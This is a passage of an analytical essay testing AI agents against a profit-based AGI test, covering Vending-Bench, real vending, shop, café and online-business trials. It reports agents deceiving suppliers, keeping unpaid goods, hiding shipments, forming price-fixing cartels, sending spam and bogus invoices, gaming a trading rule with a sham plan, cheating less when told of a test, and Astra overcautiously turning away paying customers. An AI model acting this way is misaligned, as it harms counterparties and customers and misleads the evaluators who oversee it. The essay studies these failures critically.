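A system can also make money by taking it from people who get nothing in return. *Pathways to AGI* asks whether a profit criterion should require evidence that the AI created new economic value. Truth Terminal would probably fail such a requirement, because much of the money that early holders of GOAT made came from later holders' losses. Walker reports that GOAT's total value passed $1 billion and later settled at around $80 million. Anyone who bought at the peak and held on therefore lost more than 90%.

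Fraud is still some evidence of ability. A system that talked a thousand strangers out of their savings would have shown alarming skill at persuasion and planning, and Suleyman's idea of the test as a warning would fully apply to it. But cheating often lets a system skip the difficult parts. Invoicing strangers for work that nobody has done, as one of the Bottleneck Labs agents did, takes much less skill than doing the work.

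The word "legally" in the 2026 version excludes fraud, but it still allows a system to shift losses onto other people. Suppose the gambler also borrows $100,000 from a lender who can recover nothing if the bets fail. The gambler then starts with $200,000 and needs $1.1 million to repay the loan and keep $1 million. In a fair game, the loan raises the chance of success from 10% to as much as 200,000/1,100,000, or about 18%, at the lender's expense. An online shop can similarly shift losses onto its customers by taking payment for goods that it will be unable to supply if sales disappoint.

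Morris and colleagues warn that a test aimed only at profit may create alignment risks, in which a system pursues its target in ways that people don't want. Nof1 saw a small example. In one trial, it barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's private reasoning included complaints about the rule. It then filed a new "trading plan" with a bland justification to reset the count, and resumed holding. No one lost any money, but a tester who read only the official record would have thought that the model had changed its plan.

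### A better test

A test that met these objections would resemble a clinical trial. Instead of one run with $100,000, it could have 20 runs with $5,000 each. For each run, the tester would pick a type of business at random from a long list, which might include selling lamps, translating manuals and organising school trips, so that a developer couldn't build a system for just one of them. For comparison, a human founder would get the same money, time and type of business in a similar market.

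The score would be the number of pairs in which the AI finished with more money than the human. If the two were equally good, the AI would have only about a 2% chance of winning 15 or more of the 20 pairs. The tester would announce the number of runs in advance and publish every result, broken down by type of business. *A Definition of AGI* recommends a similar breakdown for its own score, because a single total can hide a serious weakness.

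The test would count final balances in cash, after refunds, debts and computing costs. An auditor would call a sample of customers to ask whether they got what they paid for. A log would record every decision a person made for the system, including any choice between outputs. Spreading the runs across different towns and products would stop the copies from competing with each other. The comparison with the human founders would help to account for competition from everyone else, since the founders would face it too. The founders would presumably want to use AI themselves, and the tester would have to decide whether to let them. If they were allowed to, the test would instead measure what a human adds to the AI, which may well be more useful to know.

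Trading contests also need simpler strategies to compare results against. Sina reports that Nof1 plans to add some, including a buy-and-hold strategy, and to run longer contests.

The main drawback is the small sample of 20 pairs. A system good enough to win 60% of them would reach 15 wins only about 13% of the time, so the trial would usually miss a modest but real advantage. Small samples are less of a problem in forecasting tournaments, because questions are easy to produce and a single season can include many of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question, a statistically significant gap. By summer 2026 they led by 0.26 points, and if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that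 large would occur about 94% of the time.

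## Running a simulated business for a year

A test with 20 real businesses and 20 human founders would be slow and expensive. Simulated businesses are much cheaper to repeat. In the best-known simulation, Vending-Bench, an AI agent runs a vending machine. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, published it in February 2025 and later replaced it with a harder version, Vending-Bench 2. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,514.70 on the harder version after starting with $500. That is 31 times its starting money, about three times the multiple Suleyman's test requires, but the simulation leaves out most of what makes his test hard.

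### How the simulation works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a business in which each step is easy, to isolate long-run coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that a lack of coherence was keeping models that did very well in exams from becoming "digital co-workers".

At each step, the software shows the model the last 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of its history, or roughly 22,000 words. The model can use older information only if it has saved a note in one of three databases. It can also send emails, search the web, and check its money and stock. For physical jobs, it gives instructions to a second AI model, which simulates a human worker and can fill the machine, collect the cash and change the prices.

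A typical order goes like this:

1. The agent searches the web for popular products and for wholesalers near its address.
2. It emails a wholesaler. If the address belongs to a real business, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a reply, using facts about that business from the web.
3. The agent replies with the quantities it wants, a delivery address and an account number to charge.
4. The goods reach its storeroom a few days later, and an email announces them.
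5. The second model loads them into the machine. Each morning the agent learns what has sold.

Every action moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next day.

A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a can of cola has a reference price of $2.00, normal sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5, so that each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 1.5%. At $2.40, 20% above the reference price, the machine would sell 7 cans a day. The formula then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

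In the original version, the agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2 for the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price.

### The 2025 results

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,217.93, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. For the human baseline, one person with no prior knowledge of the task took the model's place for a single five-hour run and finished with $844.05. Only Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini had higher averages.

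These scores somewhat overstated the models' performance. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash. In its highest-scoring run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of restocking it from storage, and the growing stock counted towards its score.

Most breakdowns began with a small mistake about a delivery. The agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of the arrival date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had come. A person would have checked again later. In its shortest run, Sonnet concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and eventually gave him one second to pay $30,926.50.

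The evidence suggests that the models didn't stop selling because they ran out of memory. Sonnet's 30,000-token memory filled up after 51 days on average, but the model kept selling until day 102. Backlund and Petersson also tested a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, with different amounts of memory, and it did worse with more. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

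### Vending-Bench 2

The second version lasts a full simulated year, unless the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is now the bank balance at the end, so unsold stock doesn't count.

Andon Labs also made the simulated world harsher, drawing on its experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or attract the agent with one offer and then try to change the terms. Even honest suppliers push for the best deal they can get. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. But the agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

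The agent is unaided in a fairly strict sense, since no person makes any of its decisions and it is instructed to expect no help. But its tools do the physical work, so it never has to find a person to do it.

The table gives selected results, from Andon Labs' leaderboard of September 2026 and from later reports. Dashes mark averages reported without a spread.

| Model | Average final balance | Spread | Return multiple |
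|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | 31.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | 21.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | 21.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – | 18.5 |

The top score comes from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item of 15 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led GPT-6 Astra by $970, which is less than the spread between Astra's runs, so the order of the top two could easily change with more runs. The $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is even weaker evidence of a real difference, but the gap of more than $4,000 between Astra and Opus 5 is probably real.

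Andon Labs attributes the best scores to steady tool use throughout the year and low purchase prices, which the top models get by bargaining hard or finding better suppliers. Purchase prices have a large effect on profit. If a can sells for $2.50, an agent that pays $1.00 for it makes $1.50, while one that pays 40% more, or $1.40, makes $1.10, which is 27% less.

Some models get low prices by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier it paid $1.00. The rival matched the invented price, though a real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra in a lie. But the final balance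 includes whatever a model gained by cheating.

### Trend, cost and room for improvement

Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the scores of models that set a record on release, and found that the best score was rising by $822 a month. The line fits very well (R² = 0.95), but it was bound to slope upwards because a record can't fall. A company's newer model doesn't always beat its older one. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, although Grok 4.7 finished the year with more than $10,000, up from $35 for Grok 4.3.

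The models don't pay for their own computing in the simulation. A simulated year costs about $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with Astra, at the prices AI companies charge outside developers. Astra's bill is more than its starting capital, but it comes to only about $2.20 a day, roughly the same as the fee for the machine. Paying these bills would reduce Astra's return multiple from 31.0 to 29.4 and Sol's from 28.9 to 28.6, which would remove most of Astra's lead.

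Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Gemini 4 Carbon, which holds the record, made about a quarter of that. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would reach $63,000 in nearly five more years, though few trends in AI have stayed linear for that long.

The $63,000 is what a good strategy could earn, rather than what people do earn. The beginner who played the 2025 version made $344 in 67 simulated days, a rate of about $1,900 a year. The rules have since changed, so the comparison is rough, but current models are probably much better at this game than a person playing for the first time. A fair human baseline would need several people, some with experience running vending machines.

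### Competing machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, and each agent's score is its own final balance. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

Models earn less when they compete. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 in four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, 27% less than it made alone. Grok 4.7 made 25% less and Opus 5.5 made 12% less. Competition can also change the ranking. Opus 5 made more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone, but when they competed in the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000.

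Several models have responded to competition by trying to fix prices. In the July round, when all of the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) summarises. If three machines share 90 sales equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of $19.50, but a machine that charges $2.14 and wins every sale makes $57.60 until the others respond. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

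How often models collude varies widely, even among models from the same company. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start a price-fixing scheme in the Arena. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and refused every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games without colluding, so price fixing isn't necessary for winning. Price fixing is also illegal for real companies in the United States, and a profit from it would not count under Suleyman's 2026 wording.

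### Why a 31-fold return falls short of Suleyman's test

The multiple is large mainly because the starting sum is small. One machine can sell only so much in a day, so extra capital is of little use once the agent has enough money to keep it full. Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that GPT-4o mini sold only slightly more when it started with $2,500 instead of $500. If Astra made the same profit of about $15,000 starting with $2,500, its multiple would be 7, and starting with $100,000 it would be 1.15. Astra would need about 60 such machines to make the $900,000 profit that Suleyman's test requires, and the simulation gives no evidence about whether it could manage that many.

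The $500 also leaves out the most expensive item, the machine, which belongs to the agent's imaginary employer. If the agent had to buy the machine for $5,000 and could sell it for the same amount at the end of the year, its starting capital would be $5,500 and its final balance about $20,500, a multiple of 3.7. The agent also gets a storeroom and a place to put the machine.

Time is less of a problem. If Astra's profits came in evenly, it would turn $500 into $5,000 in under four months, which is within "a few months".

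A bigger difference is that the agent doesn't have to think of a business. Suleyman's 2023 version requires a system to invent a product, while the vending agent is instructed to stock popular products and buy them from wholesalers. In Andon Labs' real-money trial, the models had to think of their own businesses, and all 15 lost money.

Simulated customers are also easier to sell to than real ones. They turn up every day without advertising, and they don't need to trust the seller. If sales respond to price as in the cola example, an agent can work out the whole relationship by trying two prices for long enough to average out the noise, whereas a new online shop may sell nothing at either price.

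Finally, the agent starts with a working bank account and needs no licence, tax registration or proof of identity. This matters more for a claim that a system could do everything itself than for the 2023 version of Suleyman's test, which allows human help with such requirements.

### Coherence, and models that recognise the test

The same omissions make the simulation a good way to measure coherence, which Suleyman's test depends on heavily. Every model gets the same tools and kind of market, no bank holds up its payments, and several runs average out much of the luck. In early 2025 the best model could conclude from a late delivery that its business had failed. By September 2026 the leading models worked steadily through thousands of messages, with no sign of getting worse as the simulated year went on.

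Breakdowns have become rarer, so the top models' scores now depend more on bargaining and boldness, and a low balance is no longer a clear sign of incoherence. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark that covers several vending sites, argues that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and it also scores the separate parts of the job.

Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. 新智元 reports that it identified the simulation as a test and recalled the 2025 paper, including that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It flagged a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible exam questions, and Andon Labs had built such problems into the simulation. The model placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution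 explains only part of the poor result, since it also bargained weakly and lost track of things.

Knowing about the test could equally raise a score, because a model that remembers the formula knows how to look for the best price. It can also change how honestly a model behaves. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1. The experiment was small and took only a couple of days, but it suggests that a model's good conduct in a simulated shop may be poor evidence of how it would behave in a real one.

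Tests in real shops avoid this problem, but they can't repeat the same week. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes a compromise that Andon Labs calls "digital clones". The company copies the state of a real business into a simulation, then has different models take over from that point, as many times as it needs.

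## Running real businesses with real money

In Andon Labs' simulation, the best agents finish the year with 20 or 30 times the money they started with, but agents running real businesses have mostly lost money. By December 2026, agents had run office vending machines, a shop, a café and, in three published trials, 23 small online businesses. The only one that seems to have become reliably profitable is a vending machine in Anthropic's office.

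### Office vending machines

Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* suggests that a vending machine may be the purest form of business, because the operator buys goods at one price and sells them at another. Running one badly for a month costs only a few hundred dollars.

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the first well-known trial, Project Vend, in 2025. An agent named Claudius, running on Anthropic's Claude, managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, which was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a checkout tablet. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

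In about a month the shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800, a return multiple of less than 0.8. IntuitionLabs attributes the early losses to a discount scheme and other errors. Claudius gave 25% off to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. If a snack costs the shop $2.00, a 25% markup makes the price $2.50, but the discount lowers it to $1.88, so the shop loses 12 cents on each sale. Claudius also made other mistakes that weak demand can't explain, such as selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and passing up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15.

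Andon Labs' other agents had similar trouble. According to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), they used their tools well and handled small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

The second phase of Project Vend, later in 2025, went much better. Anthropic switched to newer Claude models and gave Claudius a record of what each item had cost. It also made Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before promising a customer anything, and added a second agent to manage it. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared. Anthropic credited the procedures more than the manager, which often approved the kind of generosity it was supposed to stop.

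By the middle of 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was very pleased with the office machine. He told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and after a year, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Petersson has an interest in the result, and he gave an impression rather than accounts. Still, his claim is fairly plausible for a small office machine, where an excellent manager can't earn much more than a decent one. It fits less well with Andon Labs' own estimate that a strong human strategy would make nearly four times as much on its simulated machine as the best model has.

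Friendly customers probably helped as well. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal put a similar machine in its newsroom, where journalists tried to see what they could get from it. They persuaded the agent to cut its prices to zero, and it gave away most of its stock, including a games console, and ended more than $1,000 in the red. Few customers would put that much effort into getting free snacks, but more would try if they knew they could get something as valuable as a console.

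### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with rent and employees. One is Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Resident (2026) reports that an agent named Luna received a three-year lease and $100,000, the same capital as in Suleyman's test, to run the store. Luna decides what to sell and sets the prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) lists a word game and several books about AI among Luna's choices in April.

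Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was losing money in September, about five months later, though its employees were content. Many new shops lose money for longer than that, especially if they pay rent, so the loss alone is weak evidence about Luna.

One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten it and needed a reminder. Most human managers would have acted well before the seventeenth late arrival. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) describes this as a wider problem with agents, which tend not to act until something prompts them. Running a vending machine hides this weakness because nearly every task begins with a message from a customer or a supplier.

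Luna only issued warnings and recommended dismissing a worker, although headlines said that an AI had fired someone. People reviewed the decision and carried it out. According to Fortune, Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's two workers. So Luna runs the shop unaided only in the sense that it makes the everyday decisions. Suleyman's 2023 version of the test would allow this much help.

The Stockholm café, which opened in mid-April 2026, has a similar division of labour. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) describes an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, that handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Human baristas do that, and Mona sends them instructions on Slack.

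The café started well, taking in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But by May it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales, Futurism reports. Much of the shortfall may have been the cost of opening rather than a running loss, because a new café has to buy equipment and stock before it can sell anything.

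Mona's purchases got more attention than its accounts. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on an order of 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Eggs and tomatoes are cheap, so these silly mistakes can account for only a small part of the $16,000.

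The café's latest sales figures are much worse than its first. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. Even at 100 kronor each, ten purchases would bring in 1,000 kronor, less than a third of the daily average of about 3,100 in the café's first two weeks. Many of the early customers probably came out of curiosity after reading about the café and didn't return.

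Tuutti also reports that on many days the cost of running the model equals or exceeds the café's revenue, leaving nothing for wages, rent or coffee beans. A cheaper model would help, but not enough, because a café with ten purchases a day couldn't pay a human manager either.

### Bottleneck Labs' online businesses

An online business needs no rented premises or baristas, and it is closer to what Suleyman had in mind. Bottleneck Labs ran two short trials with online businesses in 2026. Its *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first, which lasted 24 hours.

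The agent took over GutCheck, an iPhone app that was already on sale and had 61 users, so it did not have to think of a business. It also had $350, an email address and an unrestricted computer. It was told to "Grow this business as much as possible, now", which is similar to being told to make a profit but not the same. A day later, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 left.

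The agent spent $99.50, all of it on a service that supplies people to test apps. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, or about $89 for each of the five new users. Most of that loss was apparently the cost of running the model. The loss was also larger than the starting capital, so the return multiple would be negative if computing costs were counted.

The agent spent much of the day trying to reach customers. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from placing ads with Apple or Meta. One payment method failed because the card provider's system, which Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested properly, was broken. The browser also used up the computer's memory and froze it for three hours, an eighth of the trial, and the agent never noticed.

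The agent did have one success. It wrote to the man who runs a support forum for people with irritable bowel syndrome and asked for permission to mention the app there. When the site's defences against bots blocked it, the agent persuaded him to post the message himself. A test of business ability should allow human help that the agent finds and asks for itself, just as it allows a founder to ask a favour.

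In the second trial, seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours, and this time they had to come up with their own businesses. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair web pages that weren't winning customers, Qwen 3.8 sold checks of software projects, and Grok 4.5 rewrote CVs. The seven agents together turned $2,100 into $1,740.20, an average return multiple of 0.83. They earned nothing from outsiders, and the only payment was $5 that Grok paid to itself. Including computing costs, Bottleneck Labs lost about one and a half times the money it had handed out.

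The lack of revenue in this trial is only weak evidence that the agents' products were bad, because almost nobody saw them. Across all seven businesses, the agents' paid ads were shown 76 times in total, and the websites had 11 genuine visitors. If 4% of visitors to a good site buy something, 11 visitors would still produce no sales about 64% of the time.

The 72-hour trial is better evidence about the agents' drive. Most of them chose to sleep for more than half of the time, and the one running on Meta's Muse model slept for more than 40 hours straight. A human founder with three days to make money would at least have tried a second advertisement. Agents in both trials also sent spam, and Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen and Grok runs early because those agents had sent invoices to strangers.

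### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), published on 5 December 2026, is a more careful version of the same idea. Three current models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

Each business had the things that the app-selling agent had struggled to get. Faisal lists a US bank account, a debit card, a working payment system, web hosting, a browser and email. An agent could also start further agents to share the work. Andon Labs set four rules:

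- The agents could not contact strangers to sell them things, which ruled out spam.
- Customers had to be able to get a refund easily.
- The product had to arrive within 24 hours.
- It had to be something that the customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

The last rule is harder to meet than it sounds, because customers can get writing, the cheapest thing for an AI to produce, almost free from the same models. So an agent has to find something that people want, that it can supply by the next day, and that they wouldn't think to ask a chatbot for.

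The table breaks down the 15 losses by model, combining Andon Labs' figures with the revenue that Faisal reports.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss | Return multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 | 0.91 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 | 0.74 |

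Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit, so Astra ranked first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. According to Faisal, it also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. Andon Labs' explanation was that Astra had worked out "that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". In a sense Astra was right, because an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have done better than all 15 businesses.

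A ranking by profit can't distinguish a system too weak to run a business from one that sensibly decided not to. Suleyman's test doesn't have this problem, because an agent that leaves its $100,000 in the bank fails.

Gemini 4 Neon was the boldest of the three and did worst. It spent about $1,410 across its five businesses and made one sale, while Fable spent $1,711 and made 11. If the two had been equally good at turning money into sales, and each sale were independent, the chance of Neon making no more than one of those 12 would be under 1%. But sales aren't independent, since one good idea can bring in several, so luck with ideas may explain some of the gap. Neon also gave false information to websites and promised customers things it didn't yet have.

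It is not entirely clear how much human help the agents had. Faisal writes that the trial allowed none, but also that Astra requested it 21 times and that Neon completed tasks the other two agents sent to a human. Probably nobody helped choose products or prices, but a person was available to do some of the things that websites block agents from doing. Suleyman's 2023 standard would clearly allow that kind of help.

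### How close Fable came to breaking even

Fable's five businesses are the most informative because they had enough customers to allow some basic calculations. Spending in this table is revenue plus loss.

| Business | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescheck Desk (energy-code reports for builders) | 4 | $316 | $450 | −$134 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $338 | $841 | −$503 |
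| Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow | 5 | $44 | $325 | −$281 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | $0 | $95 | −$95 |
| Total | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | −$1,013 |

On average, Fable took in about $63 per sale and spent about $156 to get each sale. All of the sales came through Google Ads, where an advertiser pays each time someone clicks. Faisal reports that 1.7% of Fable's clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

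Suppose that all of Fable's spending went on these ads. Eleven sales at a conversion rate of 1.7% mean about 650 clicks, so each click cost about $2.64. The profit on a click is then

profit per click = conversion rate × revenue per sale − cost per click.

At a conversion rate of 1.7%, each click brought in $1.08, for a net loss of about $1.57. At 4%, each click would have brought in $2.54, for a net loss of about 10 cents. The cost of a sale would have fallen from $156 to about $66, slightly more than the $63 the customer paid. Fable would have lost about $14 per business instead of $203, and would have easily beaten Astra. The break-even rate is about 4.2%.

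So Fable fell short of breaking even by about as much as it fell short of selling as well as people do. This supports Andon Labs' view, as Faisal reports it, that current models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The 4% is also a demanding standard, because most businesses have had more than three days to improve their websites and collect reviews. On the other hand, some of the $1,711 may have gone on things other than ads, and a better website wouldn't reduce those costs. With only eleven sales, Fable's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3%, a wide range but still below 4%.

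Results also varied widely between the businesses. Rescheck Desk charged about $79 for a report and lost $134, so two more sales at the same price would have put it $24 ahead. If the four sales it made in 77 hours were its true average, it would make six or more in that time about 21% of the time. So there was a fair chance that the headline would have been about the first AI business to make a profit, even though the model was the same. Same Day Funeral Programs was much further from a profit, because Fable spent $420 on each sale and charged $169. The Santa and translation businesses took in less than $9 per sale on average, which makes it hard to profit when a click costs $2.64.

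A human owner would probably have noticed this and moved advertising money from the funeral business to Rescheck Desk, which serves builders. At the rate Rescheck Desk was already selling, an extra $400 of advertising would have brought in three or four more sales, worth about $280. The funeral business would have lost perhaps one sale, worth $169. The net gain of about $110 would have reduced the losses but not removed them. However, the trial treats the five businesses as separate companies, so Fable may not have been able to move money between them.

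Astra's caution looks worse by the same arithmetic. It spent an average of $65 on ads for each business, which buys about 25 clicks at $2.64 each. Even a business that converted clicks at the 4% rate people achieve would have had a 36% chance of selling nothing. Astra therefore stopped before it had enough clicks to tell whether its businesses were any good. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought Astra's decision to do nothing was based more on pessimism than on data, and these figures support that view. Spending $250 on ads for one business would have been a better test, and less expensive than the $325 Astra spent on ads for all five.

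None of these figures includes the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish. At the daily cost of an agent in the longer Bottleneck Labs trial, 77 hours would cost about $430 per business, more than twice Fable's average loss. This estimate is rough because those agents ran on different models, had different tools and were idle much of the time. Even with a conversion rate of 4% and 26 sales instead of 11, computing would add about $82 to the cost of each sale, which a business charging $63 can't afford. The business might be able to cover its computing costs if the agent built the website once and then ran it cheaply for months, but a three-day trial is too short to test that.

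### The trials on Suleyman's terms

| Trial | Starting money | Time | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's 2023 test | $100,000 | A few months | Approvals, bank account, contracts | Needs $1 million |
| Project Vend, first phase | About $1,000 | About a month | Physical work | Under $800 |
| Andon Market | $100,000 | Since April 2026 | Staffed the shop, carried out a dismissal | Losing money in September |
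| Stockholm café | $21,000 | Since mid-April 2026 | Made and served the coffee | Under $5,000 left by May |
| Bottleneck Labs, 24 hours | $350 | 1 day | Supplied a finished app | $250.50 |
| Bottleneck Labs, 72 hours | $300 each | 3 days | Set up accounts, stopped two runs | $249 on average |
| MMM-Bench | $1,000 each | 77 hours | Set up accounts, possibly some sign-ups | $817 on average |

The results leave out computing costs, and the café's figure leaves out the value of its equipment.

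Suleyman's target is less remote from the short trials than it seems, once it is scaled to the time they had. A business that started with $1,000 and grew at a steady rate would have $1,041 after its first 77 hours if it were on course to grow tenfold in six months, or $1,084 if it were on course to do so in three. An MMM-Bench business would therefore have been on course for Suleyman's target with a profit of between $41 and $84. With a 4% conversion rate, Rescheck Desk would have made about $290, assuming Fable's rates all rose in proportion.

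Rescheck Desk couldn't grow tenfold just by repeating its good first three days, because only so many builders search on a given day for an energy report they need by the next. Once it had reached them all, more advertising would bring in people who didn't want a report. The agent would then need another product, and Fable's other four ideas did much worse. Suleyman wanted to test planning over months, including what an agent does when its first idea stops growing, and a 77-hour run is too short to test that.

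MMM-Bench also leaves out the part of his test that involves a factory. Its agents have $1,000 and three days, which isn't enough time to invent a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and buy the stock they would need to deliver within 24 hours of an order. The agents therefore mostly sold things they could make themselves, such as documents. This makes the trial easier because a document costs almost nothing to produce, but harder because a shop can offer goods that no chatbot can.

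Andon Market has had the capital and the few months that Suleyman's test allows, but it could hardly have passed, whoever ran it. A boutique that keeps 10% of its sales as profit would need $9 million in sales to make $900,000, or nearly $50,000 a day for six months. Andon Labs put the money into a shop with a three-year lease before Luna made any decisions, whereas Suleyman's agent would be free to choose a business that could grow faster.

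None of these trials has a human baseline, which would be the most useful addition. Few people could think of a business, build it and make a profit within 77 hours on $1,000, and quite possibly most human founders would have lost more than Fable did. Testing fifteen founders would be inexpensive. It would take $15,000 in capital, plus some payment for their time, and about $12,000 of the capital would come back if they did no worse than the models.

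## OpenAI's definition: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The criterion is the quality of the work, with no starting capital, target multiple or deadline. Rescheck Desk, through which Fable sold energy-code reports to builders, lost $134. If the reports were better than a human consultant's, they would still count in full under OpenAI's definition.

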